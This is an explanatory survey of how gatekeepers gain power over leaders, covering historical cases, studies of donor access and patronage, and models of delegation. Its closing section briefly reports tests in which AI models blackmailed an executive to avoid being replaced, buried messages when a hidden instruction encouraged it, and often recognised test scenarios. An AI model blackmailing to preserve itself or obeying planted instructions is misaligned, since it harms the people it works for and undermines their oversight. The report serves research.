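| Adams | Domestic papers and appointments | Dulles and other senior officials | Some political posts | Resigned under pressure from his party |
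| Haldeman | Diary and papers | Kissinger and Ehrlichman | White House staff | Replaced within a week |
| Gor | Vetting for 4,000 posts | Cabinet members, family and donors | Recommended people, but Trump decided | Moved to an embassy |

Neither the amount of control a gatekeeper had nor the number of appointees explains who kept power. Wei controlled more than Krestinsky or Khrushchev did and lost power faster than either. Sejanus and Wei both had many appointees and still lost power.

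The power those appointees had to act without the leader seems to matter more. Members of the Soviet Central Committee could vote on who led the party, and the mayors' followers had land and weapons. A Praetorian officer or a Ming minister had no comparable way to overrule an emperor, and each had to guess what his colleagues would do. Some eunuchs of the Tang dynasty, eight centuries before Wei, held much the same position at court as he did, but they also commanded the main palace army and used it to choose several emperors.

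A weak leader also helped. Lenin was dying when Stalin served under him, and several of the mayors' kings were children, whereas Krestinsky served while Lenin was in good health. But this advantage lasts only as long as the leader does, and Wei lost it when a more determined emperor succeeded. The mayors were strong enough by the time of a succession to choose the next king themselves.

A gatekeeper may later lose supporters of this kind, because appointees who can act without the leader can also act without the gatekeeper. The Central Committee rescued Khrushchev in 1957 but removed him seven years later.

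### How far to trust the comparison

The pattern rests on very few successes. Without the mayors of the palace, the only people who kept power for long are Stalin and Khrushchev, who held the same post in the same party. The explanation would then be one party's rules. The mayors also differ from the rest in so many ways, including inherited wealth and command of armies, that the office may have contributed little to their success.

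Most of these people are also in the comparison because they are famous, and anyone choosing them already knows how their careers ended. That makes it easy to decide that a successful gatekeeper's followers could act together and that a failed one's could not. If the Guard had fought for Sejanus, its officers would now look like an excellent independent base. In a fairer test, someone who didn't know the outcome would judge each gatekeeper's supporters using evidence from before the crisis, but few records from Rome or Ming China are good enough for that.

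The complete lists of office-holders avoid part of this problem because nobody selected the names for their success. Of the 21 people who served as Soviet party secretaries between 1919 and 1929, one became the country's ruler. None of the 33 White House chiefs of staff became president, though they would have had to win an election. But these counts show only who reached the top. Adams influenced hundreds of decisions over more than five years and never tried to take Eisenhower's job, so in these counts he appears to have gained nothing from his post.

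## Statistical and experimental studies of access and patronage

Comparisons of famous gatekeepers cover only a handful of cases, but some researchers have counted meetings, promotions and tax receipts for hundreds of people at a time. They have found good evidence that campaign donors get meetings with more senior officials and that personal ties to a minister can bring a better job. Most of these studies measure what visitors gain from access or how leaders who already have power use appointments, and very few measure what the gatekeeper gains.

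The studies also vary in how well they separate cause from effect. People who see the leader often may gain influence from that access, or they may have it because they were already influential.

### Time with Stalin

Wheatcroft used the registers of visitors to Stalin's Kremlin office to add up each person's time there between 1930 and 1953. He found about 2,800 people and nearly 10,700 hours of meetings. Molotov was present for 77 per cent of that time, and the next four, Malenkov, Voroshilov, Kaganovich and Beria, for about 30 per cent each. Another count, starting in 1924, gives more than 7,000 visitors, so the two counts were probably made differently.

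Molotov's access to Stalin seems to have changed with his job. From January to November 1930, while he was a party secretary, he attended 4 of the 88 private meetings in Stalin's office. In December he became head of the government and attended 11 of 15, and he kept up roughly that rate for the next twenty years. But he was already one of Stalin's closest colleagues before December and could hardly have run the Secretariat without talking to him, so the two probably met elsewhere, in meetings that would not appear in the registers.

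Others gained access before they gained rank. Nikolai Ezhov, who ran the secret police during the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938, was present for 23 per cent of the time in 1935, when he had no seat on the Politburo. In 1937 his share rose to 66 per cent, second only to Molotov's, although he was only a candidate member. Malenkov's share was over 70 per cent in 1942 and 1943, but he did not become a full member until 1946.

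Malenkov may have risen because he met with Stalin so often. But Stalin decided both whom to see and whom to promote, so he may have called in people he already meant to use. Frequent meetings with Stalin did not protect Ezhov, who had lost his position by 1939 and was shot in 1940. Kaganovich lost most of his time with Stalin during the war but kept his Politburo seat.

Stalin's death provides a rough test of how long access to him remained valuable. In 1952 Malenkov was present for 94 per cent of Stalin's meeting time and Khrushchev for 55 per cent, the seventh-highest share. Yet Khrushchev, who controlled the Secretariat, overtook Malenkov within two years of Stalin's death. This is only one contest, and by 1952 Stalin saw visitors for just 73 hours a year, so the ranking may not mean much.

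The registers of visitors to Stalin's office leave out his holidays, which averaged 63 days a year, and everything he discussed elsewhere. They also cannot measure a gatekeeper's influence. For example, Poskrebyshev, who controlled access to the office, is not among the fifteen most frequent visitors.

### Who gets a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment to test whether members of the US Congress give donors better access. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013 the group emailed the schedulers of 191 representatives, all from one party, to request half-hour meetings. In each district about a dozen of its members, all of them campaign donors, had agreed to attend.

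The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three. In each group, one office chosen at random received an email that described the visitors as donors, while the other two received an email that called them constituents. The emails were otherwise identical, and none claimed that the visitors had given money to that particular representative. The table shows how often the offices that received each version offered a meeting with someone at a given level or above.

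| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of any kind, and that difference could easily be chance. They were much more likely to meet with a senior person. If the word "donors" had no effect, gaps as large as those in the second and third rows would appear less than 1% of the time. The result for members of Congress themselves is less certain, since a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time.

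The causation is unusually clear because only a few words differed between the emails, but the numbers are small. Of the 64 offices that read about donors, 12 offered a meeting with someone senior, compared with 7 of the other 127. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that the word "donors" may also have worked for reasons unrelated to money, since an office might have taken it as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

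The experiment also provides little evidence about whether access changed policy. Nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and some of them had never replied to the emails. We cannot tell who made the choice in each office. A scheduler may have upgraded the donors on her own initiative, followed a standing instruction or asked the chief of staff.

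Donors do not seem to get better treatment everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five US states as a field experiment and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This is probably because officials have a legal duty to answer such requests from anyone, while a representative can give a particular half-hour to only one group. If so, gatekeepers can most easily show favouritism when time is scarce and no rule determines who should get it.

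Meeting in person may matter as well. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2018) examines elections to China's national academies of science and engineering. Candidates who shared a hometown with a member of the selection committee were 39 per cent more likely to be elected. The whole advantage came from the stage that included an in-person meeting. Connected winners were half as likely as unconnected ones to have a high-impact publication, so committee members were probably not just using their knowledge of which candidates from home were good. But the stages may have differed in other ways, so the meeting itself may not explain the result.

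### What a meeting is worth

Researchers can use companies' share prices to estimate the value of access. In *All the president's friends*, Brown and Huang (2020) used White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 to identify 2,401 meetings between federal officials and executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares. They calculated each company's abnormal return, the part of a change in its share price that general market movements do not explain.

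Over the twelve days starting the day before a meeting, the average abnormal return was 0.38 per cent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $38 million. Companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's gained 0.51 per cent, and the others gained 0.27 per cent.

Executives do not get White House meetings at random, however. Brown and Huang found that companies with access were larger, spent more on lobbying and already received more government contracts. Officials may also invite an executive because the government is about to do something that benefits the company, in which case its shares would rise around the time of the visit even if the meeting itself achieved nothing.

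Two further results make it less likely that this explanation is complete. Shares also rose when the White House released its logs, especially for visits that the press had not reported, so investors seem to have valued the access itself. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 then made contacts in the Obama administration much less useful. Over the next three days, shares in companies that had visited the Obama White House did about 0.70 per cent worse than those in otherwise similar companies, after allowing for differences in donations, lobbying and contracts.

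But Trump's victory also changed what people expected the government to do. A company that benefited from Obama's policies would have lost value even if its executives had never visited him. The fall in these companies' value after the election is therefore good evidence that they had something to lose, but weaker evidence that what they lost was access to the president.

Brown and Huang also found that companies that had meetings went on to receive more government contracts and more favourable regulatory decisions than similar companies that did not. In an earlier version of the work, they estimated that profits from the extra contracts would explain only about 11 per cent of the share price gain over 51 days. The rest could reflect regulation, investors' hopes or other differences between the companies.

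Close elections provide stronger evidence of causation, because chance plays a large part in who wins. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) uses local elections in Brazil to compare companies connected to mayors who barely won with companies connected to candidates who barely lost. It counts a company as connected if it had donated to a candidate, supplied goods or services to the campaign, or had an owner who belonged to a party in the candidate's coalition. Companies connected to the winners became substantially more likely to win public contracts. This shows that connections can help companies win contracts, though a connected company might win one without ever meeting the mayor.

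### Who gets the job

Some of the best evidence on appointments comes from the British Empire. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) studies colonial governors between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, could appoint whomever he liked as governor. An independent board then began to oversee the appointments.

Xu's 2017 working version covers 456 governors in 70 colonies. Xu counts a governor as connected to the minister if the two shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university. These ties long predated the appointment, so a governor could not create one by doing well in the job. Ministers changed about every three years, usually because of politics in London, so a governor could gain or lose a connection without doing anything. This let Xu compare the same governor with and without a connection.

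Under patronage, colonial governors earned about 10 per cent more when they were connected to the minister. Each post had a fixed salary, so the increase came from moves to better-paid colonies, which were also larger and closer to London. The same governor in the same colony raised about 4 per cent less revenue a year when he was connected, largely because he granted more exemptions from taxes on trade. Both differences disappeared after 1930.

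This is strong evidence that the connections caused the promotions. The lower revenue suggests that ministers did not have a good reason to favour people they knew, such as being able to trust them to work harder or being better able to judge their ability. It is less certain that the reform solved the problem, because the reform coincided with the start of the Great Depression and other changes in colonial policy. Queralt (2024), who studied twelve African colonies from 1929 to 1969, argues that aid from London also raised tax collection, partly because career officials had replaced patronage governors.

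*Resisting Reform* (Brufal, 2025), a study of Britain's civil service reform of 1870, argues that powerful departments could keep hiring through patronage while weaker ones had to hire on merit. If this is right, a gatekeeper in a strong department may keep control of appointments even after losing the formal power to make them.

Political ties affect junior jobs too. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) used close elections and the records of all Brazilian public employees from 1997 to 2014. They found that political connections were a large factor in who got public jobs, from administrators to frontline staff.

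Results for the Chinese Communist Party are less consistent. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) examined the careers of Central Committee members. According to the findings quoted in Good Authority's *How to get ahead in China's Communist Party*, ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all helped officials rise, but strong economic growth in their provinces did not.

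Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* that candidates for the Politburo who shared a hometown or college with a sitting member were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to be chosen. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between cities and between colleges, since a good university may produce many leaders who have no interest in helping one another. The penalty was much larger when the sitting member was junior, which suggests that members of the same faction were competing. A limit on the number of people from one place is a less likely explanation, because ties to members who were about to retire reduced a candidate's chances just as much.

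The studies disagree partly because they measure different ties. Fisman and colleagues point out that earlier work concentrated on people who had worked together. A shared workplace may be a better sign of a real relationship than a shared hometown, since two people from the same city may never have met. But it is weaker evidence of cause. A rising politician may bring able people into his office, so their shared employment could be a result of their ability or of an earlier promotion. A hometown is fixed at birth, so neither could have influenced it.

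Francois and colleagues found that a leader's faction had an advantage in the Politburo and the Central Committee, but that members of the same faction competed for promotion. A leader can therefore favour his own group without every member benefiting.

### How dictators use appointments

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* examines how rulers take control from the allies who helped them into power. It tracks eight signs of personal control, four in the party and government and four in the security forces, using data on 466 dictators between 1946 and 2010. In the party and government, 166 leaders began by giving posts to loyalists, 83 per cent of them in their first year. Only 43 began with one of the other steps, such as founding a new party.

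The pattern was similar in the armed forces, where 139 dictators began with loyal appointments alone and only seven began by purging officers. Those seven lasted less than four years on average, compared with about 16 years for the 29 who purged officers as their second step.

Dictators who filled posts with supporters first and removed enemies later would look more successful even if the order of the steps made no difference. They began purging about six years after their first step, so they had to stay in power that long to be counted in this group. Half of all leaders in the data were gone within about five years, and many never had the chance to take the second step. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda call their results descriptive and leave open whether taking personal control helps a dictator last.

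The data also begin too late in each career to explain how a gatekeeper rises. They follow people who are already in charge, so a dictator who appoints loyal ministers in his first month is using power he has already won. Even a longer series would have missed the years when Stalin was General Secretary but not yet ruler.

*Reshuffles or Dismissals* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) examined what 402 authoritarian leaders between 1967 and 2020 did with more than 25,000 cabinet members after appointing them. It distinguished dismissing ministers from reshuffling them into other posts. The estimated risk that a leader would lose power in a given year rose from 6.5 to 23.5 per cent between the lowest and highest rates of dismissal, and fell from 12 to 4 per cent between the lowest and highest rates of reshuffling.

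Baturo and Olar argue that officials who expect to keep a place in the government have less reason to rebel, and that moving officials breaks up their networks before those networks become dangerous. Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire's ruler, appointed eight regional commissioners in January 1967 and had replaced five of them by August. A gatekeeper who is moved this often has little time to build an independent base, though Baturo and Olar studied ministers, not private secretaries.

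Causation could run the other way if leaders dismiss ministers because they sense a plot. Baturo and Olar controlled for failed coups, protests and several measures of a leader's strength, and the pattern remained, but they accept that they cannot prove dismissals cause leaders to fall. Their cabinet lists also do not record why ministers left. If ministers resigned because they expected the government to collapse, the study would count them as dismissed, and dismissals would appear to have caused the collapse.

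### What the gatekeeper gains

A few researchers have measured the political benefits of controlling appointments. *Patronage and Elections in U.S. States* relies on the fact that American states introduced civil service rules at different times. Parties with patronage jobs to give out were more likely to keep control of state legislatures and statewide offices, and parties long in power benefited more. The causation could run the other way, because a party expecting defeat might pass a reform to deny those jobs to its opponents. The researchers considered several other explanations and found no evidence for them.

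This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how appointment power can sustain itself. But the benefit went to a party that already controlled the state, and the clerk who kept the list of jobs may have gained nothing.

Research on China also reveals much more about what patrons give than about what they get back. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) describes the view among scholars that officials who owe their promotion to a patron implicitly agree to take the patron's side in power struggles, which is close to the bargain in Daniels's account of Stalin's rise. That support is harder to count than promotions because the struggles are secret. Xu's data likewise show that connected governors earned more, but not what they did for the minister in return.

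The missing evidence on access may be easier to collect. Commercial directories list congressional schedulers by name, and Kalla and Broockman used these directories to find email addresses for their study. A researcher could use the same directories to follow schedulers' careers and compare them with those of other staff who joined the same offices at the same time. If schedulers later reached more senior posts, access might be the reason. But representatives may also choose their most capable or trusted staff as schedulers, and those people might have risen just as far in another job.

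## Theories and models of gatekeeping

Few researchers have measured what gatekeepers gain, so much of the case that their posts give them power rests on theory. Theorists have tried to explain why a leader with the authority to decide would let a secretary or deputy decide instead. Their explanations mostly depend on the leader being short of time, information or alternatives. These explanations account fairly well for a gatekeeper's influence over particular decisions, but much less well for how someone like Stalin came to rule.

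### Schmitt's antechamber

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt gave the argument its most general form in *Dialogue on Power and Access to the Powerful* (1954), a conversation between himself and a young questioner. He argued that even the most absolute monarch depends on reports and advisers. Facts and proposals arrive every hour, and even the cleverest ruler can take in only a few of them. Anyone who supplies those few, whether a minister or a valet, already shares in the ruler's power.

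Schmitt called the space where such people gather the "antechamber" and the way through it to the ruler the "corridor". He thought good institutions could and should limit the abuses but could never abolish the antechamber. As power concentrates in one person, people fight harder over the corridor and the ruler becomes more isolated. In the end, only those who indirectly control him can reach him.

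Schmitt's historical example is Otto von Bismarck's resignation as German chancellor in March 1890. Bismarck and the young emperor, Wilhelm II, disagreed about many policies, but Schmitt thought the resignation letter was mainly about procedure. Bismarck claimed the right to receive anyone he liked in his own house, and denied that the emperor had the right to hear a minister's report unless Bismarck was present. Bormann was later in much the same position with Lammers, because he usually attended Lammers's audiences with Hitler.

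Schmitt had a personal interest in this argument. Mehring dates Schmitt's decision to support the Nazis to March and April 1933, and in 1934 Schmitt published a defence of Hitler's murder of opponents within the party. According to Pyta and Voigt (2022), in *Zugang zum Machthaber*, a collection of essays on access to rulers, Schmitt went to great lengths to get close to Hitler but relied on second-rank contacts and never succeeded. *The Solitude of Power* (Grimaldi, 2019) traces the dialogue to Schmitt's postwar interrogation at Nuremberg and reads it partly as self-defence. In it, Schmitt says at the start that he has no power, and he names Stalin and Roosevelt as examples of powerful men but never mentions Hitler. If people near a ruler share his power, Schmitt had less to answer for because he never got near Hitler. Lammers had a similar reason to stress how rarely he saw Hitler.

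Schmitt's motive does not make him wrong, but his theory is too general to test. If everyone who talks to the ruler shares his power, the theory cannot explain why Bormann mattered more than Hitler's valet. Pyta and Voigt add the useful condition that an entourage can steer a ruler only if there are few places to meet him. Wilhelm II travelled constantly between hunting estates, friends' houses and his yacht, and heard so much conflicting advice that most of it had no lasting effect. He was better able to decide in winter, when he was in Berlin or Potsdam and officials could prepare the meetings. Bismarck, by contrast, spent weeks at two remote estates, where his son and son-in-law kept unwelcome visitors away.

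Hitler's wartime headquarters were also remote, which helps explain why Bormann gained so much power after June 1941. This did little to limit the access of the generals, who were there with Hitler. Schmitt's account fits Stalin less well, because Stalin's position in the 1920s owed more to appointments and votes than to controlling access to a leader.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain more precisely how a subordinate can control a decision that legally belongs to someone else. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. A leader can always overrule her subordinate, but she has good reason not to if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

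In their model, a leader and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until someone studies them. At least one would be a disaster for the leader, so she will not pick blindly. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *B* is what the leader gains from the project that is best for her.
- *α* is the share of *B* that she gets, on average, from the project the subordinate likes best. If their aims are identical, α is 1.
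- *E* is the chance that the leader finds out which project is which.
- *e* is the chance that the subordinate finds out.

If the leader knows the answer, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, the leader can therefore expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

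Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, and the leader has time to master only 10 per cent of the questions, while the subordinate masters 80 per cent. The leader then makes 10 per cent of the decisions herself, the subordinate effectively makes 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8), and the other 18 per cent lapse. Her expected payoff is about 53, with 10 coming from her own decisions and 43.2 from his (0.72 × 60). She approves his proposals, which are worth only 60 to her on average, because rejecting them would bring her nothing.

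A leader could also put off the decision and look into it. Aghion and Tirole work out when she should do so if delay is costly. If we ignore the small effect of valuing the future less than the present, she should accept a proposal unchecked when:

α ≥ (1 − α) × h × T

Here *h* is the chance that one day's investigation would reveal the best option, and *T* is the number of days for which the decision will matter. The left side is what she loses by waiting a day, and the right side is what she can expect to gain. Suppose α is 0.75 and *h* is 10 per cent. If the decision matters for 20 days, she loses 0.75 by waiting a day and can expect to gain 0.5, so she should sign at once. If it matters for 60 days, the expected gain rises to 1.5 and she should investigate first.

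An obvious trick for a subordinate is therefore to submit a doubtful proposal just before the deadline. Aghion and Tirole note that this could backfire, because a leader who understands the trick will examine late proposals more closely.

Leaders may also choose to be overloaded. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to study the question, so a boss who is too busy to interfere gets more work out of him. In the model, the most profitable firm always gives its boss more people than she can properly supervise. But a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's has a reason to keep her ignorant, since anything she learns makes it easier for her to overrule him.

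The model fits Bormann's record. He probably had most influence on matters that Hitler cared little about, and he lost that influence over the monasteries once Hitler took notice. The model could also explain why Politburo members so rarely objected to drafts that the Secretariat circulated, since they were voting on about 2,000 decisions a year. However, members would also have rarely objected if they agreed with the drafts or were afraid to speak up.

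Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority. One is to count how often a leader overrules a subordinate, although this misses proposals the subordinate never makes because he expects to be overruled. Another is to look at whose favour people in the organisation seek. Rosenberg was a minister, yet in 1944 he took his complaint about the Gauleiters to Bormann, which suggests that Bormann had a good deal of real authority.

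The model explains little of Stalin's rise, because the leader's formal authority is fixed and the subordinate can never take it. It can explain how a secretary might steer the Politburo's decisions, but not how Stalin removed most of its members.

### Take it or leave it

A leader who can only accept or reject what someone else proposes may fail to get what she wants, even if she knows exactly what that is. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this problem using American school budgets. Typically an official proposes a budget and the residents vote for or against it. If they reject it, the district gets a fall-back budget set by law. In Oregon, for example, the fall-back depended on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. The worse the fall-back is for voters, the larger the budget an official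 can get them to approve.

The same reasoning applies to one leader and one gatekeeper. Suppose they disagree about the tax rate on imported grain, where a negative rate is a subsidy. The leader wants a rate of 0 and the gatekeeper wants 8, and each prefers rates closer to their own ideal. Only the gatekeeper can propose a new rate. If the leader rejects it, the current rate stays in place.

Suppose the leader wants a rate of 0 and the gatekeeper wants 8. If the present rate is 10, the gatekeeper offers 8 and the leader accepts, because 8 is closer to 0. If the present rate is 4, she would accept only a rate between −4 and 4. The gatekeeper prefers 4 to anything else in that range, so he offers nothing, and the rate stays at 4 even though the leader has the authority to order 0.

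| Present rate | What the leader would accept | What the gatekeeper offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 to 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 to 4 | Nothing | 4 |
| 0 | Only 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| −6 | −6 to 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the last case, the gatekeeper turns a subsidy of 6 into a tax of 6, which is no better for the leader. This result relies on Romer and Rosenthal's assumption that people say yes when they are indifferent, but an offer of 5.9 would serve the gatekeeper nearly as well. The gatekeeper has influence unless the leader already has what she wants.

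These results need strong assumptions. The gatekeeper must know what the leader will accept, there is only one round, and the leader cannot send the paper back and ask for 0. Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left repeated votes and uncertainty about voters' wishes to later work. A minister a month into the job may be in roughly the leader's position, but after five years she will probably have learned to ask for another option.

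Rosenberg's dispute with Koch over Ukraine resembles the case where the rate stays at 4, although in the dispute Hitler himself kept putting off the decision. The model fits Stalin's Secretariat poorly by the late 1920s, when ministries were writing many first drafts. The Secretariat could still choose whether the Politburo discussed a draft or voted on it by circulation, but the method of voting makes no difference in the model.

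### Three names from a hundred

A gatekeeper can limit the options for appointments in the same way, and the leader may not notice. Suppose 100 equally good people apply for a post, and ten of them are clients of the leader's secretary, who owe him favours and expect more. If the leader picked at random, she would have a 10 per cent chance of choosing a client. If the secretary gives her a shortlist of three clients, she is certain to choose one. She can interview all three and choose freely among them, and everything he tells her about them can be true.

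An auditor who knew which applicants were clients would easily catch such a list, because a random draw would produce three clients only about once in 1,350 attempts. A more careful secretary would list one client and two strangers. The client would then get the job a third of the time, so over 20 appointments the leader would choose about seven clients, compared with two if she picked at random from all the applicants.

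In reality candidates are not equally good, so a rigged list usually gives the leader a worse appointee. If the secretary showed her only his ten clients out of 100 candidates, the best of them would on average come about ninth in her own ranking of all 100. Most leaders would be satisfied with that person, and might become suspicious only if they happened to know one of the eight better candidates.

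A gatekeeper who draws up the list of candidates has much more control than one who can only object to names. If the secretary could only strike out candidates, and removed half of the 90 who were not his clients, a random choice from the remaining 55 would pick one of his 10 clients 18 per cent of the time. Bormann had this weaker kind of control over civil service appointments, because the ministries still proposed the candidates.

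Stalin's Secretariat could recommend people as well as object to them, which is why recommendations are the first link in Daniels's circular flow of power. But the shortlist example shows only how a client gets a post, not whether he stays grateful. Moscow imposed Mdivani on the Georgian party, and he later opposed Stalin in public.

### Why leaders limit able deputies

Leaders choose their gatekeepers too, and they have reason to be wary of the best candidates. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in an early model of dictators and their viziers, or chief ministers. One of them later called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning one that gives a rough idea of how things work but is little use for precise forecasts.

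*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a dictator who is sometimes vulnerable to being overthrown but cannot tell when. She can protect herself with a safe policy, but using it when she is not vulnerable leaves her worse off, so she appoints a lieutenant to warn her. His competence is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, which ranges from 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, to 100 per cent. He may secretly favour the opposition. If he lies that she is safe and she falls, he may do well under the next ruler, but if she survives, she will discover the lie.

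Suppose the dictator is vulnerable 20 per cent of the time. When a lieutenant who is right 95 per cent of the time sees signs of danger, the danger is real in 83 per cent of cases. For a lieutenant who is right only 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 27 per cent. The able lieutenant therefore knows when a lie is likely to work. Lying would be a bad gamble for the less able one, so he stays loyal even if he dislikes the dictator.

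Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes this problem worse over time. A dictator who has crushed her opponents can expect the same treatment if she loses power, so she chooses less able but safer lieutenants and makes worse decisions on their advice. They offer this as an explanation for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and point out that Vladimir Putin had given as many as seven of his former bodyguards high government posts. Francisco Franco brought able economic reformers into Spain's government in 1957, after nearly two decades in power. This looks like a counterexample, but they reply that repression in Spain had already fallen sharply by then.

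How dangerous a lieutenant is to a leader depends on his prospects under another leader as well as his ability. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, and whose choice affects the dictator's chance of survival. Bormann had little to gain from betraying Hitler because he was unpopular with most of Hitler's possible successors. This made him less dangerous than his knowledge and hard work would suggest.

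In Egorov and Sonin's model, the threat comes from an opposition outside the palace. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025), the deputy himself can try to take the ruler's place. Ruler and deputy work together through promises that no court will enforce. If the ruler breaks her promises, a coup may be the deputy's only response, because resigning could mean prison or death. If the coup succeeds, he becomes the ruler and faces the same problem with his own deputy.

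A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of deputy. Suppose the ruler must pay a deputy enough to make a coup not worth trying, so the deputy's pay equals his chance of succeeding in a coup multiplied by the value of being ruler. A weak deputy adds 12 to the ruler's income and has a 10 per cent chance of success. A middling one adds 40 and has a 30 per cent chance, and a brilliant one adds 60 and has a 60 per cent chance. The table shows what the ruler keeps of each deputy's contribution after paying him.

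| Deputy | Ruling is worth 100 | Ruling is worth 150 | Ruling is worth 100, and the ruler is good enough at politics to halve the deputy's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| Middling | 10 | −5 | 25 |
| Brilliant | 0 | −30 | 30 |

An ordinary ruler does best with a middling deputy. If power is worth more, any deputy does more harm than good, and the ruler is better off alone. A very capable ruler can do well with a brilliant deputy.

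Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, names these three results after historical rulers and their deputies. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and was often his own defence minister. Stalin had Molotov, who was competent but no match for Trotsky as a strategist or speaker. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, relied for most of his time in power on the very able İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him. A summary of the full model in *Models of Autocracy* (2026), an American Economic Association conference programme, gives a further reason to fear able deputies, who are more tempted to seize power because they would be better at holding on to it.

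A ruler might try to make her promises believable by giving the deputy an independent base, such as an office or troops of his own. Jack Paine explains in a paper from the same programme that this is dangerous, because whatever allows someone to defend what the ruler has promised him also makes it easier for him to attack her.

Lenin's choice of Stalin as general secretary fits the example quite well. In April 1922 Lenin had more authority than anyone else in the party and could appoint an able organiser with little risk to himself. Lenin had his first stroke the next month, and in January 1923 he dictated a note proposing that the party find a way to remove Stalin. Stalin himself had not changed, but Lenin's illness had improved his chances of taking power.

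Bormann's case shows a weakness in treating competence as a single quality. He was very good at paperwork and at anticipating Hitler's wishes. But he had no troops or popular following and would have had little chance of ruling Germany, so Hitler could benefit from his ability at little risk. A ruler should worry about whether a deputy could replace her, which may have little to do with how well he runs an office.

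Models with one ruler and one deputy also leave out the people who decided the contest in the Soviet Union. Stalin won majorities in the Central Committee and at party congresses against several rivals at once, rather than seizing power from Lenin in a palace coup. Egorov and Sonin concede more generally that a model with a narrow set of actors deprives everyone else of agency.

### A second source of information

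Most of these models give the leader only one person to rely on, and their results change greatly when she has two. Schmitt doubted that a second source would help. He told of the caliph Harun al-Rashid visiting the taverns of Baghdad in disguise to learn the truth, and wondered what the caliph could have learned there. He also wrote that Frederick the Great of Prussia, in old age, trusted only his valet, Fredersdorf, who became influential as a result.

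But Schmitt's Frederick had replaced one source with another. A leader who keeps both can compare them. In the example of formal and real authority, suppose a second adviser enables the leader to master 50 per cent of the questions instead of 10. The subordinate's share of decisions then falls from 72 to 40 per cent, and probably further, because he has less reason to prepare.

A rival who can make proposals weakens a gatekeeper even more. If the present tax is 10 and another adviser who wants a rate of 3 can also make a proposal to the leader, she will choose 3 over the gatekeeper's 8. The gatekeeper could beat that proposal only by offering a rate even closer to 0, which he would like less than 3. Similarly, if a secretary lists three of his clients for a job and someone else adds three candidates who are not his clients, the chance that a client gets the job falls from certainty to one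 half.

A second source has to be independent of the first to be of much help to a leader. Suppose each of two advisers hides bad news half the time. If they decide separately, the leader misses only a quarter of it. If the second adviser relies on the first one's summary, the leader still misses half. Stalin benefited from summoning junior officials because they knew things their superiors might have left out. Two ministers who both depended on Bormann for news of Hitler's wishes would have been much less useful to each other as sources.

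Egorov and Sonin add that relying on anyone's private information means sharing power with that person. A dictator who allows a free press to check on her officials gives some power to whoever influences the press. A second source of information therefore reduces the first gatekeeper's power without returning all of it to the leader.

Having the information is also not enough if the leader misjudges whom to trust. Aghion and Tirole assume that she knows how far her subordinate's aims differ from hers, so she would know when to check his proposals. The Tianqi emperor received Yang Lian's list accusing Wei Zhongxian of 24 crimes and still backed Wei.

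## Tests of AI models as assistants and recruiters

Theorists usually assume that gatekeepers have their own aims. Researchers can partly test whether an AI model acts as if it had aims by giving it an invented inbox or a pile of résumés. Most of these tests use large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models have strongly favoured AI-written text, and some have buried messages when a hidden instruction encouraged it. Many models from 2025 blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, though in a scenario that researchers had designed to provoke blackmail. How any of these models would behave in a real office is much less certain, partly because newer models often identify a scenario as a possible test.

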